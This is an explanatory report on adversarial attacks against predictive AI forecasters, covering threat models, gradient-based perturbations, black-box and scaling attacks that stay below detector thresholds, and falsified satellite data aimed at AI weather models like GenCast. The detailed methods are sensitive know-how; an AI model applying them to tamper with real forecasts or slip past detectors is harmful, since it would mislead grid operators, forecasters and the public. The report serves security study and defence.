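# Security threats to predictive AI: attacks on models that forecast from historical data

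## What is a predictive AI system, and where can an attacker reach it?

A predictive AI system is a machine-learning system that takes in data about a case and estimates something not yet known, such as tomorrow's wind at an airport, the price of a share in an hour, or the load on a power grid at six in the evening. Engineers train it on records of many past cases and their outcomes, adjusting it until its estimates come close to those outcomes. Generative AI, the branch behind chatbots and image generators, instead produces new text, pictures or code, usually in answer to a prompt. An attacker who can change the incoming data, the past records or the model itself can change the prediction.

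In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks that divides AI systems into predictive and generative ones and lists the attacks on each. The predictive class includes regression, where the output is a continuous number, and classification, where the output is one of a fixed set of labels, so it covers face recognisers and spam filters as well as temperature forecasts. Forecasting models, which take a record of past values and output future ones, are a small and rather neglected part of this class. The taxonomy's list of the data types most common in the research includes images, text and tabular records, but not time series.

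Forecasting differs from tasks such as deciding whether a photograph shows a stop sign because nobody has to judge what the correct answer is. Instruments will record tomorrow's wind speed, for example. Errors come to light quickly, though only after people have acted on the forecast. GenCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, produces its forecasts with diffusion, a technique familiar from image generators, but it still counts as predictive AI here because its forecasts can be checked against the weather that follows.

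### How far AI forecasting is in use

Weather services have gone furthest in adopting predictive AI. For decades they relied on numerical weather prediction, which solves the physical equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves national weather services across Europe, built a machine-learned alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). According to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025), the centre tested it from October 2023 and made it operational on 25 February 2025. On 1 July 2025 the centre added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather, which it runs alongside the physics-based system (ECMWF, 2025). Second versions of both AIFS models went live in May 2026.

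The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models in operations since late June 2025. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of the blended guidance it uses for storm tracks and intensity, according to its operations chief, Dan Brown, in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Human specialists still make the final decisions. Britain's Met Office is more reserved. In *Exploring future forecasting*, it describes physics-based models as the foundation of its forecasts and warnings, and it is assessing Google's WeatherNext 3 in experimental settings.

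In 2026, forecasters can therefore usually compare an AI weather forecast with a physics-based one. This comparison helps them catch errors in the model, but it is much less useful for catching errors in the data, because both systems generally start from the same estimate of the present atmosphere, and a false estimate would distort both forecasts.

It is harder to tell how widely finance uses predictive AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 81% of the financial firms surveyed had adopted AI, but the most common uses are internal ones such as process automation, and time-series techniques are less common than generative AI. In a survey published in October 2026 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, 86% of 196 firms reported using AI. Legal 500's *AI In Financial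 Services* (2026) notes that 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed AI agents, software that can take actions on its own, but warns that the results describe the participants and not the whole sector. Only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected to use agents for tasks such as executing trades, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which relays the Financial Times.

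These figures don't measure how many firms use a price-forecasting model whose output goes to a trader or a conventional trading program. Firms have little reason to advertise this, and the number is uncertain.

### The path of one forecast

A wind forecast for the day after tomorrow begins with measurements from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys and, above all, satellites. Space agencies calibrate the satellite measurements and send them over dedicated networks. According to *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026), ECMWF receives about 800 million observations a day and, after quality control, makes about 60 million available to its physics-based forecasting system, most of them from some 90 satellite instruments.

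Next comes data assimilation, which merges the observations with a short-range forecast into one estimate of the atmosphere's present state. Meteorologists call the result the analysis. A single odd reading has limited weight here, since it competes with its neighbours and with what the previous forecast led the system to expect. The analysis then goes into the model. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write the step that most single-forecast AI weather models perform as

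x̂(t+Δt) = x(t) + f_θ( x(t), x(t−Δt), … )

Here x(t) is the current state of the atmosphere, x(t−Δt) is the state one step earlier, and f_θ is the learned function that predicts the change. The model's parameters, θ, are the numbers set during training. The model's output then becomes its next input. With six-hour steps, a two-day forecast takes eight rounds, all of which depend on the one or two initial states.

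The service publishes the forecast, and people act on it. A grid operator might schedule reserve power, or an airport might change runways. Two days later, instruments record the actual wind, and the service compares it with the forecast. The records can also be used for training. ECMWF trained the current ensemble version of AIFS on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, for the years 1979 to 2022, and then fine-tuned it on its own operational analyses from 2018 to 2024. An analysis used to start a forecast can therefore later become training data for the model.

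A trading firm uses a similar chain of steps. An exchange sends out prices and orders, a data vendor passes them on, and the firm cleans them, converts them into inputs such as returns and volumes, runs its model and trades. But market data record what participants do rather than physical conditions such as temperature, so anyone with a trading account can add to them by trading. When the firm buys on a forecast, it also helps push the price up, whereas a wind forecast doesn't affect the wind.

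The table sets out who has access at each stage, whether or not anyone has ever misused it.

| Stage | Weather service | Trading firm |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | People with physical access to a station; operators of stations and satellites | Any market participant; publishers of news that the model takes in |
| Transmission | Network operators, or an intruder between instrument and centre | Exchange, data vendor, or an intruder at either |
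| Quality control | Staff who set the filters; outsiders who keep their changes within the limits | Staff at the firm or its vendor; outsiders whose orders look normal |
| Preparation of inputs | Insiders; authors of the processing software | Insiders; suppliers of ready-made indicators |
| Model | Insiders; whoever can alter a model file or software library before the service installs it | Insiders; outside suppliers of models and computing |
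| Published forecast | An intruder in the distribution system | Insiders, since the firm normally keeps the forecast to itself |
| Decision | Anyone who can mislead the forecaster or the user directly | Staff or programs with authority over orders |
| Outcome | People with access to the instrument that records it | Participants whose trades move the price |
| Retraining | Anyone whose earlier changes remain in the archive | The same, often with a shorter delay |

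Outside suppliers deserve more attention than the single row suggests. In the British survey, third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated most important, Lewis Silkin reports. According to 凤凰网, only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of such systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's security assurances.

The chain from weather observations to forecasts is also getting shorter. ECMWF has built a prototype that forecasts directly from the latest 30 hours of observations, without an analysis, and *From observations to forecasts* (ECMWF, 2026) lists real-time quality control among the difficulties. WeatherNext 3 also takes in live satellite and observational feeds. Shortening the chain is attractive because it saves time, but skipping the analysis removes a stage at which false readings are compared with a physical model of the atmosphere, and it is not clear that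 a learned model will filter them as well.

### What an attacker can change

Training and inference are the two phases in a model's life. In training, an algorithm searches for the parameters θ that make the error on past cases as small as possible. For the single-forecast version of AIFS the measure is the mean squared error:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ( yᵢ − F_θ(xᵢ) )²

Each xᵢ is a past input, yᵢ is what then happened, F_θ(xᵢ) is the model's forecast, and N is the number of cases. Squaring makes one large error count for more than several small ones. Inference is the use of the finished model, with θ fixed, to make a forecast from a new input x.

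Input manipulation, which the technical literature calls evasion, changes x, the data that a finished model receives, so that its forecast changes. Poisoning changes the records (xᵢ, yᵢ) from which engineers train the model. If the attacker alters the parameters θ directly, for instance by tampering with a model file at a supplier, NIST calls this model poisoning. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted during training, that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose. The attacker usually needs control of both the training records and later inputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe it as the only attack in the literature that requires both, though an attacker who controls the training code can also plant a backdoor. In extraction, the attacker recovers details of the model, such as its structure or parameters, typically from its outputs, without changing the forecast.

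Some of these distinctions are less clear in forecasting. The NIST taxonomy separates attackers who can alter the labels (the correct answers) of training examples from those who can alter only the examples. That makes sense for photographs, where someone other than the photographer supplies the label. In a temperature series, the correct answer is a later reading from the same thermometer, so an attacker who controls the thermometer can alter both. A false reading that distorts today's forecast may also stay in the archive and be used when engineers next retrain the model.

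### The parts of a threat model

A claim that a forecasting model can be attacked is of little use without a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, capabilities, knowledge and resources.

NIST sorts goals under three headings. An attack on integrity makes the model produce the predictions that the attacker wants, such as a forecast of calm before a storm. An attack on availability keeps users from getting timely and reliable forecasts, either because poisoning has ruined the model across the board or because costly queries have slowed it down. An attack on privacy draws out restricted information about the model or its training data. For weather, where much of the data is public, the third goal matters less than for a trading firm whose model is its livelihood. (For generative models NIST adds a further goal, misuse, where a user gets round the limits that the provider has set.)

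The taxonomy defines an attacker's capabilities by what the attacker can access. It lists control of the training data, the model, the inputs at the time of use, and the source code, as well as query access, which is the ability to send the model inputs and read its outputs. Whether the attacker can change the labels is recorded separately.

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its structure and training data. A grey-box attacker knows part of this, and a black-box attacker can use only the model's inputs and outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call the white-box assumption very strong and defend it mainly as a test against the worst case. It is more plausible for weather models, because some of them are publicly documented or released. In *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (August 2026), Google DeepMind announced that it was releasing its cyclone-forecasting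 model as open source, and ECMWF's public page for its operational ensemble model, *AIFS ENS 2.0*, gives details of the model's data and training. An attacker can use a downloaded model to learn which readings matter most, but still needs access to the instruments. An attacker targeting a trading firm can influence the market data, but the firm's model is secret and outsiders can seldom even query it. Such an attacker may prepare the attack on a surrogate model, a stand-in built for that purpose, and hope that it also works on the real one.

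The attack budget limits how much the attacker may change. Researchers usually write

x′ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where δ is the perturbation, the change that the attacker adds, and ε is the budget. The double bars stand for a measure of size, and the choice of measure says a good deal about the attacker. If ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any single value, the formula describes someone who can touch everything but must keep each reading plausible. If it counts the values that change, it fits someone who holds three weather stations out of thousands. A third common measure takes the square root of the summed squares, and so limits the overall size of the change. In image research the budget usually reflects what a human eye would miss. Nobody looks at a weather analysis in that way, so a realistic budget has to come from the filters and from the number of instruments within reach. In a market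 it has to come from money, because every order ties up capital and another trader may accept it.

The NIST definition of evasion is based on classification, where an attack succeeds if the model picks the wrong class. A forecast can only be more or less accurate, so it needs a different definition of a successful attack. Average error across the globe is a poor measure of harm, because harm depends on how the forecast is used. Changing a wind forecast from 24 to 26 metres per second would hardly matter to someone planning a walk, but many wind turbines shut down at about 25, so the change may determine how much reserve power a grid operator buys.

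### Bad forecasts without an attacker

Most wrong forecasts are not caused by attackers, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude plain inaccuracy from their taxonomy. Some inaccuracy comes from how models are trained. Beucler and colleagues explain that a model trained to minimise squared error does best by forecasting the average of the possible futures, so it tends towards a smooth compromise when several sharply different storms are possible. They also point out that AI models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes that were absent from the training data. Other errors come from ordinary software faults. For example, ECMWF released a new version of AIFS in August 2025 to correct a fault in its rain forecasts. Brown writes that even good hurricane models can "wildly flip" their tracks from one run to the next.

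Instruments fail too, and observations arrive late or not at all. A new trading rule or a warming climate can make accurate records a poor guide to the future, which has much the same effect as poisoning.

Unlike a fault, an attack introduces an error that a person has chosen for its effect. Faults at separate stations mostly cause errors in different directions, so a system that combines many readings can average them out. An attacker picks the readings that most affect the forecast and shifts them together. A model that handles random noise well may therefore still fail under attack.

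A single bad forecast may not be enough to tell which of these has happened, and an attacker can exploit that. Vassilev and colleagues give an example from industrial plants, where operators often retrain attack detectors on recent operating data because normal signals drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can get the detector to accept them as normal and miss a later attack.

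## How can a small change in recent data produce a large change in a forecast?

A trained forecasting model is a fixed mathematical function, so anyone with a copy can calculate how much changing any reading would change the forecast. An attacker who can also alter live data can use this calculation to find changes that are too small to be noticed but add up to a large shift in the forecast.

### Finding the perturbation

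As before, x is the data that the model receives, F_θ(x) is its forecast, y is the outcome, δ is the perturbation and ε is the attack budget. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants the forecast to be as wrong as possible, in whatever direction:

maximise L( F_θ(x + δ), y ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is a measure of error, usually the squared difference. In a targeted attack, the attacker has a particular value z in mind and wants the forecast to come close to it:

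minimise L( F_θ(x + δ), z ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Targeted attacks fit most real motives better. For example, a company that sells electricity a day ahead might profit from a demand forecast that is too high but lose money on one that is too low.

Attackers can't try every combination of changes to thousands of readings, so they use the gradient, a list with one number for each reading that shows how fast the error L rises as that reading rises. Engineers use much the same calculation during training to adjust the parameters θ and reduce the error. The attacker keeps θ fixed and changes the readings to increase the error.

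The simplest method takes a single step:

δ = ε · sign( ∇ₓ L )

Here ∇ₓ L is the gradient, and the sign function keeps only the sign of each component. Every reading moves by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the error. For a targeted attack, the attacker measures L against z and reverses the signs. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, trace this "fast gradient sign method" to Goodfellow and colleagues, who developed it in image research.

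Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign( ∇ L( F_θ(x + δ), y ) ) )

The step size α is smaller than the budget, and the projection Π cuts back any change that exceeds it. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget. PGD takes more computing time than the one-step method but generally finds a more damaging perturbation.

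### An example with 10,000 inputs

Suppose a forecasting model multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Now suppose every input is too high or too low by e.

If the signs of the errors are random, the 10,000 contributions of ±0.01e largely cancel. The typical size of their sum is √10,000 × 0.01e = e, so the forecast changes by about as much as a single reading did.

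Suppose a model forecasts temperature by adding up 10,000 past readings, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every reading with a positive weight by 0.05 degrees and lower every reading with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change then raises the forecast by 0.0005 degrees, and together they raise it by 5 degrees, which is 100 times the change to any one reading. Random errors of the same size mostly cancel out, so they typically shift the forecast by only 0.05 degrees. The chance that they would shift it by even 0.25 degrees is less than one in a million.

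In general, for n inputs with weights of size w, random errors of size e shift the forecast by about √n·w·e. Errors whose signs match those of the weights shift it by n·w·e, which is √n times as much. This ratio is largest when all the weights are equally large, as they are here. Real forecasters often give a few recent readings much more weight than the rest, which reduces the ratio.

The damage an attacker can do depends on the sum of the absolute values of the forecaster's weights, which is 100 in the earlier example. A forecaster that averaged its 10,000 inputs would give each a weight of 0.0001, for a sum of 1. Errors of size e whose signs match the weights would then move the forecast by only e, while random errors of that size would move it by about a hundredth of e. A forecaster can therefore have a wide gap between the effects of matched and random errors without being fragile.

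The effect also depends on how many inputs the attacker can change. An attacker who controls only 100 of the 10,000 inputs can move the first forecaster's output by only e if each reading changes by e. To move it by 100e, the attacker would have to change each of those readings by 100e, which a simple range check might catch.

Neural networks are not linear, but for small changes they behave almost as if they were:

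F_θ(x + δ) ≈ F_θ(x) + ∇F_θ(x) · δ

In a neural network, the gradient takes the place of the weights, so small errors matched to it still add up. But the gradient depends on the data, while a linear forecaster's weights stay the same from day to day, so a perturbation that works on Monday's readings may have little effect on Tuesday's. The gradient also changes as δ grows, which is why PGD keeps recomputing it, and the effect of a large perturbation need not be proportional to its size. Some models first sort their inputs into bins, so a tiny change may have no effect until a reading crosses into the next bin. The factor of 100 is specific to the example, and finding the factor for a given network requires an experiment.

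### What is different about time series

The formula for an untargeted attack contains the outcome, y. A researcher working with archived data can look y up, but a real attacker has to act before the outcome is known. Attackers therefore usually substitute the model's own forecast on clean data. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) does this, defining the attack as the perturbation that moves the expected forecast furthest from its value on clean data. This substitute is imperfect because pushing up a forecast that was already too low can make it more accurate. A targeted attack doesn't need y because the attacker chooses the target, z.

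The attacker also gets only one chance to change each reading. A model that uses the last 96 values will use the same reading in 96 successive forecasts, and the reading may be copied to other databases in the meantime. Many published attacks compute a separate perturbation for each forecast, so the three o'clock reading might be 2% too high in one forecast and 2% too low in the next. To do this, an attacker would have to rewrite the record every hour, which would be easy to detect.

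Su and colleagues tested how well attacks work when each reading can have only one false value. They allowed changes of up to 10% and attacked four recent neural forecasters. On data from electricity transformers, their best method raised the mean squared error by 10.9% on average, and by 13.8% for the worst-affected model. PGD, which they adapted to the rule by picking one of its conflicting changes at random, raised the error by 4.6%. On road-traffic data, PGD and several other methods did not increase one model's error at all. These effects are modest, and a real attacker would probably do less well, because the researchers used the true future values to build the attack.

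Many forecasting systems take in several related series, such as the output of neighbouring wind farms, so an attacker can target the forecast for one series by altering the data in another. Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, attacked the forecast for one series by changing a few past values in a small number of others. Protecting only the series whose forecast matters most is therefore not enough.

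Errors can also carry forward when a model, like the AI weather models described earlier, uses each forecast as its next input. Suppose each step multiplies the error by a factor a. After h steps, an initial error d from a false reading becomes aʰ·d. If a is 1.05, the error more than triples over 24 hourly steps. If a is 0.9, it shrinks to about 8% of its original size.

### Attacks on probabilistic forecasts

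A probabilistic forecast gives a range of possible futures with their likelihoods. In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) presented what they believed to be the first attack on neural networks that make such forecasts. They attacked DeepAR, a design that Amazon had included in its SageMaker toolkit. At each step, the network outputs the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of a bell curve. The program draws a random value from the curve, feeds it back in as the next input, and repeats this until it has a complete future. Many such runs make up the forecast.

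The randomness is an obstacle to the attacker, who needs the gradient of an average over random draws. The researchers got round it by writing each draw as

yᵢ = μᵢ + ηᵢ · σᵢ

where ηᵢ is a random number that does not depend on the data. Once the program has drawn all the η values, the rest is an ordinary function of the inputs, and the gradient follows in the usual way. An alternative method, which makes less use of the network's internal structure, needed larger perturbations for the same effect.

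The researchers tested the attack on forecasts of share prices and electricity use. In the electricity test, the model used a week of hourly readings from one of 370 households to forecast the next day. The attacker tried to push the forecast for the eighteenth hour 50% above or below its original value. When the size of the changes to the readings was capped at 1.0 in the paper's units, the forecast was at least 20% too low in 70% of cases. The altered forecasts often followed the original closely for the first few hours and then fell well below it, so a user who checked only the early hours would have found little wrong. Altering a batch of 256 sequences took about three hours on one graphics card, which is too slow for an attacker who wants to alter hourly data as they arrive.

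*Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (Naveiro, 2021) also studies how to drive a forecast to a chosen value, but for an older family of statistical models that update their estimates as data come in.

The method of Dang-Nhu and colleagues works for any statistic of the forecast, including its spread, but they only tested it on expected values. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua developed attacks on the spread and on the whole distribution in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025). They tested these attacks on regression and classification, not on time series, so the effect on forecasts remains an inference.

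An attack that makes a forecast's range too narrow is worrying for power grids, because an operator decides how much reserve to buy partly from the forecast's uncertainty and might buy too little. The attack would also be hard to spot afterwards, because a single outcome near the centre of the forecast fits a narrow range as well as a wide one. It takes many outcomes to show that the stated range was wrong.

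### Time-series foundation models

Time-series foundation models are large forecasters pre-trained on many different series so that users can apply them to new data with little or no further training. Developers publish the parameters of several of these models, so an attacker can often download the same model the victim uses.

In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked six time-series foundation models on eight datasets covering solar power, electricity use, electrical transformer readings, weather, road traffic, cloud computing, sales and births. Each model received 128 past values. The attacker could change the last 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them by up to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the variance of the input.

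The researchers ran PGD on only four of the six models, because the other two, Chronos and TabPFN-TS, sort values into bins and so give no usable gradient. They attacked all six with SimBA, a black-box method that makes a small change, queries the model, and keeps the change if the forecast moves the way the attacker wants. The table shows how much the average error rose, averaged over all the budgets, from the least to the most affected dataset.

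| Model | PGD (white-box) | SimBA (black-box) |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 1,459% to 4,879% | 96% to 399% |
| TimeMoE | 4% to 81% | 37% to 160% |
| UniTS | 6% to 146% | −1% to 23% |
| Moirai | 31% to 163% | 6% to 72% |
| Chronos | not tested | 5% to 111% |
| TabPFN-TS | not tested | 52% to 250% |

The headline result, an error up to 50 times as high, comes from TimesFM alone. On clean electricity data, TimesFM's average error was 27% of the average load. The PGD attack raised it about 28-fold, to more than seven times the average load. No grid operator would act on such a forecast, so the result is better evidence of numerical instability in the model than of an attacker's ability to mislead its users unnoticed. An attacker who wanted the forecast to look credible would have to keep the error much smaller.

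The perturbation budgets were also large. For a series with a variance of one, the largest lets the attacker move every reading by a full standard deviation, though Zhang and colleagues call some of their perturbations "minimal".

TimeMoE's low figures under PGD understate its vulnerability. SimBA, a black-box attack, did more damage to it on almost every dataset, even though a white-box attacker has more information and could also run SimBA. PGD's gradient method failed here, probably because TimeMoE routes data through different parts of its network, which disrupts the gradient. A model that resists PGD may still be easy to attack in another way.

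UniTS held up better than the other models under SimBA, and it was nearly as accurate as TimesFM on clean electricity data, with an average error of 28% of the load. A model can therefore be accurate without being extremely fragile, although Zhang and colleagues found that the more accurate models were often more vulnerable. They suggest that training on several tasks at once helps UniTS, but they did not test this separately.

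Targeted attacks had mixed success. The researchers tried to flip a forecast upside down, scale it, add a steady drift, or shift only part of it. Under PGD, the TimesFM forecast moved 58% to 80% of the way to the flipped, scaled and drifting targets. The UniTS forecast moved 45% of the way to the flipped target, but an attempt to halve it left it further from the target than before the attack. Attempts to shift only part of a forecast mostly failed, except on TimesFM and, to a small extent, Moirai. This limits the attacker, who may want to change the forecast only for a single hour of peak demand.

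The readings closest to the start of the forecast had the most influence. Longer inputs made clean forecasts more accurate but also gave the attacker more values to alter. When the researchers extended the input from 128 to 512 values and let PGD alter half of them, the error rose more than sevenfold. This fits the linear example, in which the shift grows with the number of matched errors.

Zhang and colleagues did not test a simple baseline, such as a forecast that repeats the value from the same hour yesterday. If an attacker changes each reading by at most ε, that forecast changes by at most ε, and so does an average of the last seven days. These forecasts don't magnify errors, but they pass them on in full, so a false reading of one standard deviation would harm them too. The rises of 18% to 31% that PGD caused in TimeMoE, UniTS and Moirai on electricity data may therefore be no larger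 than the rise for a simple method. The rise for TimesFM would almost certainly be larger.

*TS-Fault* (2026) compares 21 forecasters on data with structural faults, such as a broken daily rhythm or series that no longer move together. On clean data, TimesFM had the second-lowest squared error, and Chronos and Moirai also did well. On faulty data, these three had the highest errors of the 21. A likely explanation is that they rely on patterns learned from other series and cannot adapt when the current series breaks them. The faults were not attacks and were not chosen to suit a particular model, but the result makes it harder to treat TimesFM as a lone exception. It also suggests that Chronos's moderate score against SimBA is a poor guide to how well it would forecast from a different kind of bad data.

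Attackers can also use queries to attack language models adapted for forecasting. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) describes an earlier method that misleads such models with small changes to their input, without access to their gradients.

### State-space forecasters

A state-space model condenses the past into a short list of numbers, the state, and updates it with each new reading:

sₖ₊₁ = A·sₖ + B·xₖ

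The matrix A determines how much of the old state is kept, and B determines how strongly a new reading affects the state. Another matrix turns the state into a forecast. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) studies a neural forecaster called Spacetime, which stacks several layers of this type.

One study let the attacker make any change that did not set off a detector, instead of setting the usual arbitrary limit on the size of changes. This is closer to a real intruder's position. The study tested two detectors. The first was a neural network that compressed the data, rebuilt them, and raised an alarm if the copy differed too much from the original. The second compared each new reading with the earlier forecasts of it.

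For the main experiment, the researchers trained the model on one customer's hourly electricity use, to forecast 12 hours from the previous 84. Its forecasts were off by 6.53% on average. They then trained it further on attacked data, a defence known as adversarial training, and attacked it again. Even after this training, the attack raised the average error from 46 to 225 under the first detector and from 46 to 108 under the second.

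The perturbation behind the larger figure had a total size of 634, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If that total refers to one 84-hour input, a rough calculation allows a comparison with a crude forecast that repeats the same 12 hours from the day before. The crude forecast depends on only 12 readings, so an attacker who spread the whole perturbation evenly over them could shift it by about 183 in each hour. The neural model's error rose by about 179. By this measure it was no more sensitive than the crude forecast, although readings that were wrong by 183 might well have set off the alarm.

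Anand and Pappas also constructed attacks without any access to the forecaster. They started from the observation that the model is roughly linear close to any given input, so that if all readings are 10% higher, the forecast will be about 10% higher as well. The attacker can then simply multiply the input by a factor c. If the original forecast was nearly right, the error after the change is about |c − 1| times ‖y‖, the overall size of the coming values. To stay below an alarm threshold τ with a safety margin s, the attacker chooses

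c = 1 ± (τ − s) / ‖y‖

If the coming values have an overall size of 2,500 and an attacker can introduce an error of 400 without triggering the alarm, they can raise or lower all the readings by 16%. The attacker needs to know the alarm threshold and the size of the future values, but doesn't need gradients or queries. The researchers took the size from the actual data, while a real attacker would have to estimate it, perhaps from the previous day.

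On three other datasets, scaling caused at least 33% more error than PGD with a small step size, which is a weak baseline. On daily births in the United States, PGD left the error almost unchanged, at 379.5 against 379.1 on clean data, while scaling raised it to 922.4. On river flow, the error under PGD was lower than the one reported for clean data. In the electricity test, where Anand and Pappas also ran PGD with a larger step, scaling raised the error about as much as PGD did.

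Scaling the input would work just as well against a forecast that repeats yesterday's values, since doubling the input doubles the output. The weakness is therefore not specific to state-space models. It matters because an attacker may not need to steal or copy a model to distort its forecasts, provided they can change the data feed and the alarm is not too sensitive.

The study also analyzes how errors grow in a simplified linear version of the model, where the forecast is H·x for an input x and some matrix H. An attacker who adds a perturbation of total size one can shift the forecast by at most the largest factor by which H can stretch an input. If the state updates amplify errors, the bound on this factor rises exponentially with the length of the input or forecast. In tests on simple linear predictors trained on a noisy sine wave, the error under attack rose steadily with both lengths.

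### Electricity load and wind power

Much of the evidence so far comes from electricity data, partly because large sets of meter readings are public. Chen, Tan and Zhang studied attacks on load forecasts in *Exploiting vulnerabilities of load forecasting through adversarial attacks* (2019). Grid operators use these forecasts to decide which power stations should run. They may have to buy expensive power at short notice if the forecast is too low, and they pay for unneeded capacity if it is too high.

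An attacker with access to a stream of meter readings must decide when to interfere as well as how. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) studied this choice using minute-by-minute data from one household in a public data set and 25 houses around Austin, Texas. Their attacker knows the model but can store only recent data, and changes fewer than 10% of the time steps. At the attacked steps, the forecast error was up to 2.42 times as high as under a similar attack that ignored timing. The attacked readings were also harder for a detector to distinguish from normal ones.

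The factor of 2.42 comes from comparing two attacks, so it does not show how much worse the forecast became than on clean data. The attack by Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues also strikes when the model's range of likely values is wider than usual. This normally means that the model is less certain, although they describe these as the moments when it is most confident. Forecasts at such moments tend to be worse anyway, which may explain part of the reported advantage. The strategy could still make sense for an attacker, because many of the attacked steps fell in periods of peak demand, when a wrong forecast would do the most harm.

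The effect of one meter's false readings depends on what the forecast covers. One household hardly affects the forecast for a city. One household matters more in a virtual power plant, a group of small generators, batteries and consumers that an operator runs as if they were one plant. *Detect, Repair and Audit* considers a case in which corrupted readings from local meters bias a local control centre's forecast, and the virtual plant then makes wrong decisions on the electricity market. An intruder in the system that collects the readings could alter many of them at once, all in the same direction.

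For wind power, Su and colleagues mention one attack, by Heinrich and colleagues, who used PGD against two types of neural network. Physics also makes wind power forecasts sensitive to small changes. Between the speed at which a turbine starts and the speed at which it reaches full output, the power in the wind grows with the cube of its speed, so a wind speed that is 10% too high produces a power estimate that is about 33% too high. Power forecasts for the next day rely heavily on weather forecasts, so an attacker who can change the forecast wind speed does not need to tamper with the power company's model or meters.

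## Can AI weather forecasts be manipulated?

In published experiments, researchers have made AI weather models predict storms, heat and heavy rain that never came, and miss some that did. They had a full copy of each model and directly changed the atmospheric state its forecast starts from. It would be harder to do the same by falsifying measurements, because weather services combine each measurement with many others and an earlier forecast before running the model.

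### What data assimilation does to a false reading

Meteorologists call the short-range forecast that goes into data assimilation the background. For a single temperature x, with a background value x_b and readings y₁ to yₙ, the assimilation program looks for the x that minimises

J(x) = (x − x_b)² / σ_b² + Σ (yᵢ − x)² / σ_o²

Here σ_b is the typical error of the background and σ_o is the typical error of a reading. The solution is an average that gives more weight to the more accurate sources.

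Suppose the true temperature and the background are both 20 °C, and every source has a typical error of 1 °C. If the only thermometer in the area falsely shows 24 °C, the analysis is 22 °C. If nine other thermometers nearby correctly show 20 °C, the analysis is just under 20.4 °C.

The error can build up, since each analysis is the starting point for the next background. If the weather did not change and the lone thermometer kept showing 24 °C, the next two analyses would be 23 °C and 23.5 °C. With nine accurate thermometers nearby, the analysis would never go above 20.4 °C, so false readings do the most harm where instruments are sparse.

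A real system solves this problem for millions of values at once and accounts for the links between them. *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of a single temperature reading over the North Pacific that was 1 °C above the background. The system linked the warmer reading to a clockwise pattern of winds at and above that point, as expected from the physics of the mid-latitudes. An attacker who falsifies a temperature reading therefore also changes the wind estimates, in a pattern that the assimilation system largely determines.

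Automatic checks discard readings that differ too much from nearby readings, earlier readings or the background forecast. An attacker therefore gains more from many small errors than from one large one.

### How GenCast makes a forecast

GenCast predicts the state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead, x(t+Δt), from the current state, x(t), and the state 12 hours earlier, x(t−Δt). A two-day forecast takes four of these steps.

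Each step begins with a map of random noise. A neural network, d, removes some of the noise, guided by the two known states, and repeats this at lower and lower noise levels until a weather map is left:

zᵢ₊₁ = d( x(t−Δt), x(t), zᵢ, σᵢ, σᵢ₊₁ )

Here zᵢ is the partly cleaned map and σᵢ is its noise level. Starting from a different map of noise produces a different forecast, and a set of these forecasts shows the range of possible weather.

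### The attack on GenCast

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) presented what they describe as the first attack on AI-based weather forecasting. Their attacker wants to change the forecast for a particular region, knows all the model's parameters, and can make small changes to both of the weather states the forecast starts from.

The assumed attacker controls a weather satellite in polar orbit, and could be an insider, an intruder at a ground station, or the country that operates the satellite. Satellites supply about 90% of the data used in assimilation, the step that estimates the current state of the atmosphere. A satellite in polar orbit scans the whole Earth roughly every 12 hours, so its data can influence that estimate everywhere.

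The attacker needs the gradient, which is hard to calculate for GenCast. By the researchers' count, GenCast runs its network 40 times in each step, so a two-day forecast takes 160 runs, and calculating the gradient through all of them would take too much computing power. The random noise also makes the attack harder, because a perturbation that works with one map of noise may fail with another.

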